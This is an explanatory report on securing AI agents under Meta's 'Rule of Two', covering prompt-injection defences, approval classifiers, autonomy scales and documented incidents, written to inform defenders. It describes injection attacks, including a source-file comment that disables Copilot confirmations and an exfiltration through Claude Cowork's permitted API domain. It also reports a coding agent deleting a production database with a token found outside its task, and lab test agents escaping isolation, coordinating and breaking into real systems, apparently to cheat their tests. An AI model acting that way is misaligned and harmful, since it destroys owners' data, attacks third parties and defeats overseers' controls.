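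Dongol proves that the early lock makes every plan relatively secure, however susceptible the model is to injections, if at the first untrusted read the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. He checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the timing of the model's compliance doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's replies. It also excludes the many agents in use whose model chooses each call as it goes along.

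The theorem doesn't cover usefulness, as Dongol points out. An agent can't answer an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn its sending tool, and a monitor that denies every call passes the test trivially. Someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### Human approval

For an agent that needs all three properties at once, Meta's fallback is supervision, usually by a person who approves the agent's actions. Email-Bot's draft check and the travel assistant's confirmations use the same approach on a smaller scale. A supervised agent stays almost as capable as an unrestricted one, but it has to wait for approval, and the protection depends on how carefully the person reviews its actions.

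The best recent evidence on this is the trial mentioned earlier, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which only 13.6% of developers refused a planted dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

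Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts work badly. The participants had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it may also have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher for approval to be a reliable barrier.

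People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and are easier to judge than shell commands, though users may also reject plans because they dislike the approach. It seems sensible to ask people rarely, and about something they can understand.

Exactly what the person approves also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and her approval permits the agent's next use of the sending tool. An injected call sends her private data and uses up that permission, so the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. If she instead approves the exact message, the injected call can send only that message. A developer who adds a confirmation step should therefore tie each approval to the recipient and the full content.

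An injection may also turn off the approval step. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked users to confirm terminal commands but could edit project files without asking, including a settings file that turned off all confirmations. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an attack (CVE-2025-53773) in which a comment in a source file made the agent change that setting and then run a command, so the attack did not depend on a user approving something carelessly. Microsoft's code editor now asks before the agent edits such files.

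Meta's exception also allows a program to do the reviewing, and Anthropic's auto mode attempts this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks in a two-week pilot. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in normal use should be lower, but an attacker who can keep trying will also look for weaknesses.

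*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system from Amazon that is meant to save human attention for decisions that need it. The agent may act without asking if the system can undo the action or if the owner limited the action's reach in advance. A second model reviews all other actions and discusses them with the agent. The system asks a person only if the two models still disagree, and it shows that person the proposed call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict. This should produce far fewer prompts, but the two models may agree on a bad action, and the paper does not treat the review as a security boundary.

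### How CaMeL tracks data

Removing a property also blocks many harmless actions. Flow tracking instead labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks only specific transfers, such as sending a private document to a stranger. The best-known design for agents is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model has tools but never reads untrusted material, and another reads that material but has no tools.

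Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the task of sending a summary of all job applicants' details to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. A single CaMeL agent with access to the database, Slack and email would handle the task as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no applicant data. It writes a short Python program that queries the database, has another model summarise the result and sends the summary to Julie on Slack.
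2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the query and stores the result in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the stored text, including the attacker's instruction, and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send an email even if it wants to obey.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks where the summary came from and whether the security policy lets Julie receive it. It then sends the message to Slack. The program has no line that sends an email, so the attacker gets nothing.

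The attacker can still affect what the summary says. Untrusted data can also determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. The policy check becomes essential if untrusted data supplies more than the summary's wording. For example, if the user asked the agent to send the summary to whoever the database names as the hiring manager, the attacker could change that name, and only a policy on who may receive applicant data would stop the message.

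### CaMeL's results and its cost in usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on tasks that several agents had to complete together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The researchers turned off CaMeL's security policies because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. The result therefore measures only the benefit of separating the plan from the data.

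They also built an attack that beats a group of CaMeL agents. A coordinating agent gets the applicant data from a database agent, has it summarised, and asks a notification agent to send "this summary" to Julie, followed by the text. The notification agent treats the whole message as an instruction from its user, so its planning model reads the attacker's sentence as a trusted request and adds a line that emails the data to the outside address. Each agent followed its own rules, but the "untrusted" label was lost when the text passed between agents. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced attack success to 0.0%, but it also made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models.

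Other tests found larger losses of usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly generated test cases. Without any defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 2.5% did, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could be one successful attack against three. The difference in completed tasks is too large to put down to chance. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also found that fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded with CaMeL on several newer models, while the share of completed tasks varied widely between models.

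CaMeL's protection against new tool calls does not depend on whether a model recognises an attack. A filter that preserves 90% of an agent's usefulness may seem preferable, but its tests may not have included adaptive attacks, which defeated the filters in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains why the loss depends so much on the task. A planner that has to write its program before it sees any data can handle "summarise this and send it to Julie", but it can't easily handle "find out why this program crashes", because each debugging step depends on the result of the last one. An agent could make a new plan after each result, but the planner would then need some information about that result, which could contain an injection.

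### Restricted answers and typed programs

One solution is to stop the model that reads untrusted material from passing free text to the agent that acts. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which this quarantined model can return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, or an item from a list the developer wrote in advance. In one case study, a shopping agent judges products by customer reviews, any of which could contain an injection. The quarantined model reads each review and gives the agent that makes the purchase only two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.

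An attacker can't fit an instruction into a number from 0 to 10. Attack success fell to zero in all three case studies, which also included a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. But a seller can write a glowing fake review and get a 10. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model, since it would mislead the agent without giving it a new task. The developer also has to know in advance which facts will matter, because a score can't convey, for example, that a reviewer found the shoes excellent but a size too small.

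*SPA* (2026) applies a related method to agents that keep working across many requests. For each quarantined step, its planner writes a question and specifies the form of the answer. The quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan. Specifying the form at each step is more flexible than using one fixed list for the whole agent.

Hu and colleagues relax the restriction further. Their Explore Agent reads untrusted material and gives a Safe Agent short hints in ordinary language about what to do next. They limit the length of the hints and run an injection detector on each one. In their tests, the pair remained useful on long programming tasks and prevented the attacks. The design assumes that short injections rarely work on the strongest models, which has been observed in current models but could stop being true. Jacob and colleagues' restriction doesn't need that assumption because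 an attacker can't put a command into a yes-or-no answer.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language to control the flow of data. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly. A program needs values called capabilities to do things like write a file or use the network. Each function's type records which capabilities it can use, and the compiler checks this before the program runs. Private documents come in a sealed container that accepts only functions with no capabilities. An agent can therefore write a function that counts the words in a secret contract, but if the function also tries to write the contract to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects the program.

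Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that must compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The agent writes a program that fetches the contracts, computes the differences, sends them to a separate model without tools to summarise, and writes the result to a permitted file. The model that wrote the program never reads the contracts, so it can't leak them even if its provider is hostile. In their experiments, agents could write such programs with no significant loss in task performance. The protection depends on the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the program, and a summarising model that doesn't retain what it reads. Someone also has to build suitable typed tools for each kind of agent.

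### Whether to count properties or track flows

Dongol's second paper adds a test for hijacking that can be used to compare many of these repairs on one scale. An agent fails if injected text makes it do something that the reference agent would never do for the same user. The table lists his verdicts on small model agents. Some verdicts hold for any injection of the kind he models, and others only for the particular attack he studied.

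| Repair | Prevents added leaks | Prevents hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw them between the untrusted and the private read | No | No |
| Return them while untrusted text is still in the context | No | No |
| Return them only in a fresh session | Yes | Yes |
| Allow only one fixed web address | Yes | No |
| Approve the next use of a tool | No | No |
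| Approve the exact call | Yes | Yes |
| Quarantined model without labels on its answers | No | Yes |
| Quarantined model with labels that block private answers | Yes | Yes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No |

Withdrawing tools and tracking data flows can both work, but either can fail if the developer leaves out a step. For example, if the developer uses a quarantined model without labels, or CaMeL without its policies, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the model quote private notes in a message the agent was already going to send.

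The repairs differ in how much legitimate work they block. In one of Dongol's cases, an agent pays a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. Withdrawing the payment tool before the agent reads the bill stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from paying the legitimate bill. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks the attacker's account, though an injection can still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

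The main argument for counting properties is that an assessor can do it from an inventory, without running the agent. The result stays the same when the owner switches models, and a manager with no security background can understand it. But the count treats every combination of A, B and C alike. A mail assistant that can offer strangers a free appointment slot fails the count, even if it could never attach a contract to the message.

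Flow tracking can permit that assistant, because it controls the contract and the appointment separately. But the owner has to trust an interpreter or compiler, correct labels on every source, and a policy written for the task. An assessor can't tell from a list of permissions whether any of this works. As with the notification agent, a single handover without labels can undo the protection.

Removing a property also requires software that works, so defenders of counting can overstate this difference. Antigravity's ignored files and Copilot Cowork's mail to the user were both restrictions that seemed adequate but failed in practice. Without running anything, an assessor can confirm that the owner meant to remove a property, but has to test whether the agent can still get it another way. Those tests are usually simpler for a missing tool than for a system that tracks data through every step.

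The two approaches also work together. L3M applies a form of the combination rule to individual processes, so no process that can read private data may also send data out. Once a step of a job opens private source code, that step and all later steps in that job have no network access. The rule still depends on the owner's choices, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M will not stop a person from giving one agent both the source code and access to any website.

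An owner should therefore first check how many of the three properties the agent needs. If it can do its job with two, removing the third takes less work than building a flow tracker and is easier to verify. If it needs all three, a flow tracker is a better safeguard than repeated permission prompts, provided that its policies are turned on and outsiders who know its design have tried to break it. Under Meta's rule, such an agent could run without a person watching only if the tracker qualifies as a reliable means of validation, but the rule includes no test for whether it does.

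### What widely used products had adopted by late 2026

Several large products have adopted parts of the idea behind the combination rules, usually by restricting C-send. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, described earlier, is the clearest example. Its limits are fixed rules that the model can't waive, even if an injection misleads it. Willison reports that OpenAI made it available to free and paid personal accounts and small-business accounts from June 2026. It is optional, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone because it removes some functionality.

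Claude's chat product restricts which pages its fetching tool can open, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can by default send traffic only to certain domains. In January 2026 PromptArmor got around Cowork's limit because one of the permitted domains was Anthropic's own API. An injected instruction could supply the attacker's API key and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

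Salesforce lets its Agentforce agents generate links only to trusted addresses. It introduced this limit in 2025, after researchers found that a domain from which the product could load images had expired. They registered the domain and received customer data there. A list of permitted addresses needs regular checks, since a safe domain can get a new owner.

Flow tracking was available to users of these tools through TACIT, which is open source and works with unmodified agents such as Claude Code and Copilot. That doesn't mean the agents' makers have built it in.

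Makers of coding agents have moved towards automated approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in that mode, compared with 19.03% with full access and no review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result.

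These agents keep all three properties, and a classifier supervises them. Willison agrees this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he has decided to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems, rather than rely on the classifier alone.

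## Harm that the three-property test does not catch

An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still do serious damage. Willison (2025) praised Meta's rule in a post of 2 November, part of his online series *Prompt injection*, but later added a correction. Meta's diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled the overlap between untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe". Willison objected because that pair can do harm by itself. The newsletter copy of the post includes the praise but not the correction, so anyone who read only that copy may think he endorses the rule without reservation.

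### Untrusted input and the power to change things

Suppose a club uses an agent to remove spam from its forum. The agent reads every post (A) and can delete posts (C-change). Everything on the forum is public, and the agent can't send anything elsewhere. A spammer posts an instruction to delete the whole archive, and the agent obeys. The club loses years of discussion even though nothing was stolen. An assessor who looked only for private data would have recorded only A and C for this agent, and the rule would have allowed it to run unsupervised.

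Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied to Willison that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox or one isolated from production, may write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" to its user's security. On this reading, the forum is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

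This answers most of Willison's objection, but it makes property B harder to judge because the assessor has to ask both whether the agent can read anything sensitive and whether it can alter anything important. The answers differ for the forum. Ayzenberg's test also covers only harm to the agent's own user. An agent that reads the web and posts on strangers' sites could spread spam without touching any system that matters to its user. Meta lists spam among the threats that its rule does not address.

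### Why a list works better than a count

If A and C-change are dangerous together, no limit on the number of properties separates the dangerous agents from the rest. The four properties A, B, C-send and C-change can form 16 combinations. The Rule of Two forbids three of them: A and B with C-send, with C-change, or with both. Lowering the limit from two properties to one would forbid ten, which would rule out the forum agent but also an agent that reads its owner's mail and can only show a summary.

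A list of forbidden sets can be more selective. It needs two entries:

- {A, B, C-send}, which allows an outsider to steal data.
- {A, C-change}, which allows an outsider to damage something.

The set {A, B, C-change} no longer needs its own entry because it contains the second entry. This list forbids five of the 16 combinations. It adds two to Meta's three, an agent with only A and C-change and an agent with only A, C-change and C-send.

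C-change on this list has to mean a change that matters. Otherwise the list would forbid an agent that reads web pages and saves notes in its own scratch folder, and it might forbid Meta's research browser, which fills in forms on websites. The earlier test, whether the effect outside the conversation is hard to undo, would exempt the scratch folder and most search forms but not an order form.

With that threshold, the list and Ayzenberg's reading of the rule will usually lead to the same verdict. The list is easier to apply correctly because the assessor judges how important a change is while looking at the tool that makes it. Under Meta's rule, the assessor has to make that judgement under property B, and may find no private data and stop looking. Willison regretted that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of the Rule of Two. Two out of three is indeed easier to remember,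 which may matter most in a talk to developers, but a two-line list is short enough for anyone who has to certify an agent.

Some harms do not require untrusted input. An agent that can irreversibly delete records can delete them by mistake. For accidents, the power to make a serious change is therefore unsafe on its own, but forbidding it would rule out most useful agents. The sensible response is least privilege, which Meta tells developers to keep applying alongside its rule.

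### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the event to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

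According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent the deletion request. This erased both the production database and Railway's backups of it, which were stored on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

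Crane's account is not neutral, because he blames both Cursor and Railway and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote it. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also reports that Railway later recovered all the data. According to Tom's Hardware, users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay.

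The agent later wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The case does show that written instructions were not enough, since Crane says his project's configuration included explicit safety rules and the agent deleted the volume anyway.

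Crane mentions no attacker and no text from outsiders. By his account, the agent had B and C-change, the same two properties as Meta's internal coder, which the Rule of Two allows to work with little human intervention. A token limited to managing web domains would have prevented the deletion, but filtering the agent's input by author would not have. The delay Railway has since introduced would have made the deletion easy to reverse.

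### Why permissions alone cannot identify a mistake

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) distinguishes harm that an agent causes its owner directly from harm that an attacker causes by manipulating the agent. Its eight categories of harm to owners include the destruction of assets and "unauthorised autonomy", in which an agent takes a consequential step without asking for confirmation when it should have. Zhang and Jiang point out that the same action can be harmful for one owner and routine for another. A request to delete a disused test volume is ordinary maintenance, but it looks much like the request that wiped out PocketOS's bookings. To tell them apart, a safeguard needs information about what the owner has authorised, which a list of permissions does not record.

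Zhang and Jiang built a program that checks each action against the owner's policy and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. It caught 18 of 28 scenarios in which an agent destroyed assets and 35 of 50 in which it exceeded its authority, with no false alarms in either category. These results are encouraging but probably too favorable, because Zhang and Jiang wrote the scenarios after tuning the program, and they do not treat them as an independent test. The program still missed about a third of the destructive actions, so an owner who used it would also need to limit the agent's permissions and have a way to undo its mistakes.

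### Laboratory agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards off, in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. It reported in August that the agents got around the isolation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

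METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

No outsider directed the agents. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the solutions online. METR thought the attack had more to do with learning how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On any of these accounts, a defence against prompt injection by outsiders would not have addressed the cause.

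OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual coincidence of impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. None of these is a permission, though the messages worked much like prompt injection. An assessor who assigns A only to text that an outsider could have written would not have marked these messages. Catching such a case requires treating messages from other agents as untrusted, even if none of those agents has read anything from outside.

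After OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs. The models had been given the task of breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden information, but they reached the open internet and attacked real systems, mostly mistaking them for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own.

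The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest continued its attack after recognising that a system was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Both companies tested their models without the protections used in their public products. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. METR did not set out to check OpenAI's claims. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, but they show that agents can cause this kind of harm without an attacker.

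### Permissions on paper and permissions in fact

In each of these cases, an assessor who relied on the documents would have counted the wrong permissions. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and neither company knew. The false statement may have made matters worse, because the models took it as evidence that the systems they found were simulated. A statement in a prompt does not remove a permission, so an assessor should never accept such a statement as proof that an agent lacks C-send.

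The error at PocketOS concerned a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. The token was valid for every operation in Railway's interface, on production as well as staging. He writes that nothing warned him of this when he created it. An inventory based on the token's purpose would have listed minor control over domains and omitted the ability to destroy the database.

The gap at OpenAI was harder to see. Its agents had permission to install software packages through an internal service. METR explains that this minimal permission also let them leave messages for each other, because the service's makers had not designed it to keep different users' activity separate. Agents then found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet.

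Two simple tests would probably have exposed the first two gaps. One is to try to reach an outside address from inside the agent's environment, and the other is to try each token on a harmless operation that it should not allow. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have found its problem sooner if it had carefully checked every route to the internet and monitored the logs live. Such tests need repeating because, as OpenAI warns, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap. OpenAI recommends continually using one's own agents to attack the environment.

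Testing known routes won't reveal a flaw that nobody has discovered. Such flaws weaken one advantage of counting properties, which is that the result stays the same when the owner switches models. The declared permissions stay the same, but if a permission is anything a system is technically able to do, a model that can find new flaws has more permissions than a weaker model in the same environment. OpenAI concludes that agents can "combine vulnerabilities, credentials, and permissions into attack paths" that separate assessments may miss. It therefore recommends several independent barriers, so that a single flaw is not enough to let an agent out.

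The Anthropic incidents raise a similar problem for property B. Even an assessor who had known about the internet connection might have approved those agents, because they held no sensitive data and the Rule of Two allows such agents to read outside material and act on the internet. The agents then broke into sensitive systems using basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities. Anthropic now regards advanced agents as "a substantial threat on their own", even in environments without sensitive information.

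One response would be to count every agent as having B if it has open internet access and a model capable of breaking into weakly protected systems. This fits the definition of a permission, but almost every capable browsing agent would then break the rule. For ordinary use, it seems better to count only access that someone has granted or left open as B, and to limit separately which outside systems the agent can contact. Agents told to attack systems need much stricter isolation, however many of the three properties they have.

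### Ten documented incidents

The table applies the Rule of Two to ten published cases. The descriptions of Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2024, the Air Canada chatbot, Slack AI and Meta's internal agent come from Zhang and Jiang, who summarise other people's reports. The Air Canada chatbot offered a customer refund terms that the airline had not authorised. Meta's agent posted to an internal forum without permission and exposed operational data for two hours. The marks and verdicts are judgements based on the published accounts. "Flagged" means that the rule would have required the owner to remove a property or supervise the agent.

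| Incident | Properties | Attacker | Flagged by the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, hostile calendar invitation (January 2024) | A, B, C-send | Researchers | Yes |
| Air Canada chatbot (February 2024) | A; no B or C reported | None | No |
| Slack AI, leak from private channels (August 2024) | A, B, C-send | Researchers | Yes |
| GitHub MCP server (May 2025) | A, B, C-send, C-change | Researchers | Yes |
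| EchoLeak (June 2025) | A, B, C-send | Researchers | Yes |
| ServiceNow agents (November 2025) | A, B, C-send, C-change | Researcher | Yes, if the assessor counts the linked agents together |
| Meta's internal agent (March 2026) | B, C-send, C-change; A not reported | None | Only if it also had A |
| PocketOS (April 2026) | B, C-change; A not reported | None | Only if it also had A |
| Anthropic's tests (disclosed July 2026) | On paper, no internet access; in fact A, C-send and C-change, with B after the break-ins | None | No |
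| OpenAI's tests (July 2026) | On paper, isolated with limited package access; in fact all four after the agents got out | None from outside | Not as designed |

Published incidents are not a random sample, so the even split between attacks and other failures does not show how common each is. All five attacks are demonstrations by researchers, who look for injections in well-known products and publish what they find. Accidents become public when a victim complains or a company discloses them. Many owners have good reason to keep quiet, and others may not know that anything happened. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

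The two laboratories' disclosures came nine days apart, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that this does not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic's disclosure is unusual in giving the number of runs it searched, of which about one in 23,500 was affected. That rate comes from tests in which people had told the models to break into something, so it can't be applied to office assistants. METR, an independent investigator, admits that it made some judgement calls partly to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions.

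A few cases are still enough to show that a rule can miss a kind of harm. The Rule of Two would have flagged all five attacks, as expected of a rule written to stop injections, but it would not clearly have flagged any of the other five incidents. None of the ten is a successful injection against an agent with only A and C-change, so Willison's correction is supported by argument rather than by a case in this table.

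A flag might not have prevented the harm either. Many coding agents can read web pages or other people's code, and if PocketOS's agent could, it had all three properties. The owner might then have complied with the rule by cutting off the agent's access to outside material. The agent would still have had the token and could have deleted the same database.

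## Whether a combination of permissions measures autonomy

In the most alarming of those incidents, nobody was directing the agents step by step. Many people have such agents in mind when they ask for rules on autonomous AI. A regulator might hope to identify these agents by counting A, B and C, since an assessor can do that from an inventory.

### Reach, autonomy and capability

A regulator may want to know what a system can reach, how autonomous it is, and how capable it is. An inventory of permissions shows what the system can reach. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person directing, approving or watching each step. Capability is how well it performs tasks, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks.

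Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate reach from autonomy with the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its sums, it has a lot of autonomy and almost no reach. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more reach and less autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) follows them in separating autonomy from capability, so a high benchmark score doesn't make an agent autonomous.

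Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests how far capability and autonomy can differ. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn (from when Claude starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because METR counts a person's working time and Anthropic counts the model's. Anthropic nonetheless concludes that users give models less latitude than the models could handle.

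### The Rule of Two as a trigger

Under Meta's rule, an agent with the combination of properties "should not be permitted to operate autonomously". The combination is therefore a condition for restricting an agent's autonomy rather than a measure of how autonomous the agent is.

An agent can have properties A, B and C without being autonomous, since Meta's rule allows all three if the agent is supervised. If every developer followed the rule, only supervised agents would have all three, and a regulator who took a high count as a sign of autonomy would wrongly rate them as the most autonomous. In Meta's internal coding agent, for example, filtering the input lowers the count and lets the agent work with less supervision.

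Supervision in Meta's sense doesn't always involve a person. Meta concedes that some desirable agents will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether oversight agents could give the approval instead. An agent supervised by another agent might comply with the rule while running for days without human involvement.

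The count can give a little information about autonomy if the assessor marks agents as Meta does. Meta treats its travel assistant as lacking C because a person confirms each booking, so under this method C partly means "acts outwardly without confirmation". But a reader can't tell from the total whether a person confirms the agent's actions, because filtering the assistant's input or removing its private data would also reduce the count to two.

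### Scales that grade autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
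2. Collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but has no other influence.

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels of autonomy, without changing its model, its tools or the computer it shares with the user. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the operator level, the lowest, the user chooses what to read while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At the observer level, the highest, the agent finds the literature, analyses the data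 and delivers a finished report. An assessor would give this agent A, B, C-send and C-change at every level, because it can always read web pages, open the user's files and run code.

An inspector has to run an agent to grade it on this scale. Feng and colleagues propose that the agent first attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen score, it belongs at the observer level. Otherwise a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then more actively, until the agent reaches the score. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

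The result of this procedure depends partly on the agent's capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent may succeed without help because the tasks are easy, and need help with harder ones.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent by reading its code instead of running it. They rate it low, middle or high on each of five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and how well people can observe what it does. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, they check the setting that determines whether an agent always asks for human input, never asks, or asks only about when to stop. They also check the settings that show whether it can run code, whether it runs inside an isolated container, and whether its exchanges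 have a limit.

This method treats permissions as part of autonomy because two of its attributes, actions and environment, describe what an agent can reach. The scores for ten AutoGen applications show why it helps to keep the attributes separate. GPT-Academic could run arbitrary code with access to the internet and the local machine but always consulted its user, while AutoTx had only preconfigured tools inside a container and never consulted anyone. Adding up each application's scores would have hidden this difference. Someone inspecting the code can also misjudge supervision, because an agent that consults the user may be directing several others that never do.

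*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper by the European think tank Interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy to help courts decide whether the user or the developer should pay when an agent causes harm. The level depends on how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how open its access to tools and outside systems is. An inspector would therefore need to see the agent's range of tasks, user controls and connections. Interface acknowledges that turning the levels into a working test is a key challenge. One difficulty is that an agent can rate high on one variable and low on another. For example, an agent that can use the whole web but whose user controls every step doesn't fit neatly at either end of the scale.

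In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by scoring autonomy separately. They compare agent platforms on six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy, and deployment (where the agent runs). The autonomy axis, which they adapted from Interface's levels, runs from agents that need an instruction for every action to agents that operate continuously without human oversight. They classified eight platforms, mainly from documentation and code repositories.

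Documents were not enough to determine the autonomy level of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. By design, it proposes actions and the user approves each one, which puts it at level 2. But many users choose "allow always", and it then carries out complex goals from start to finish, at level 4. That choice doesn't add a tool or give the agent access to a new data source, so an inspector has to see the particular user's settings to know the actual level.

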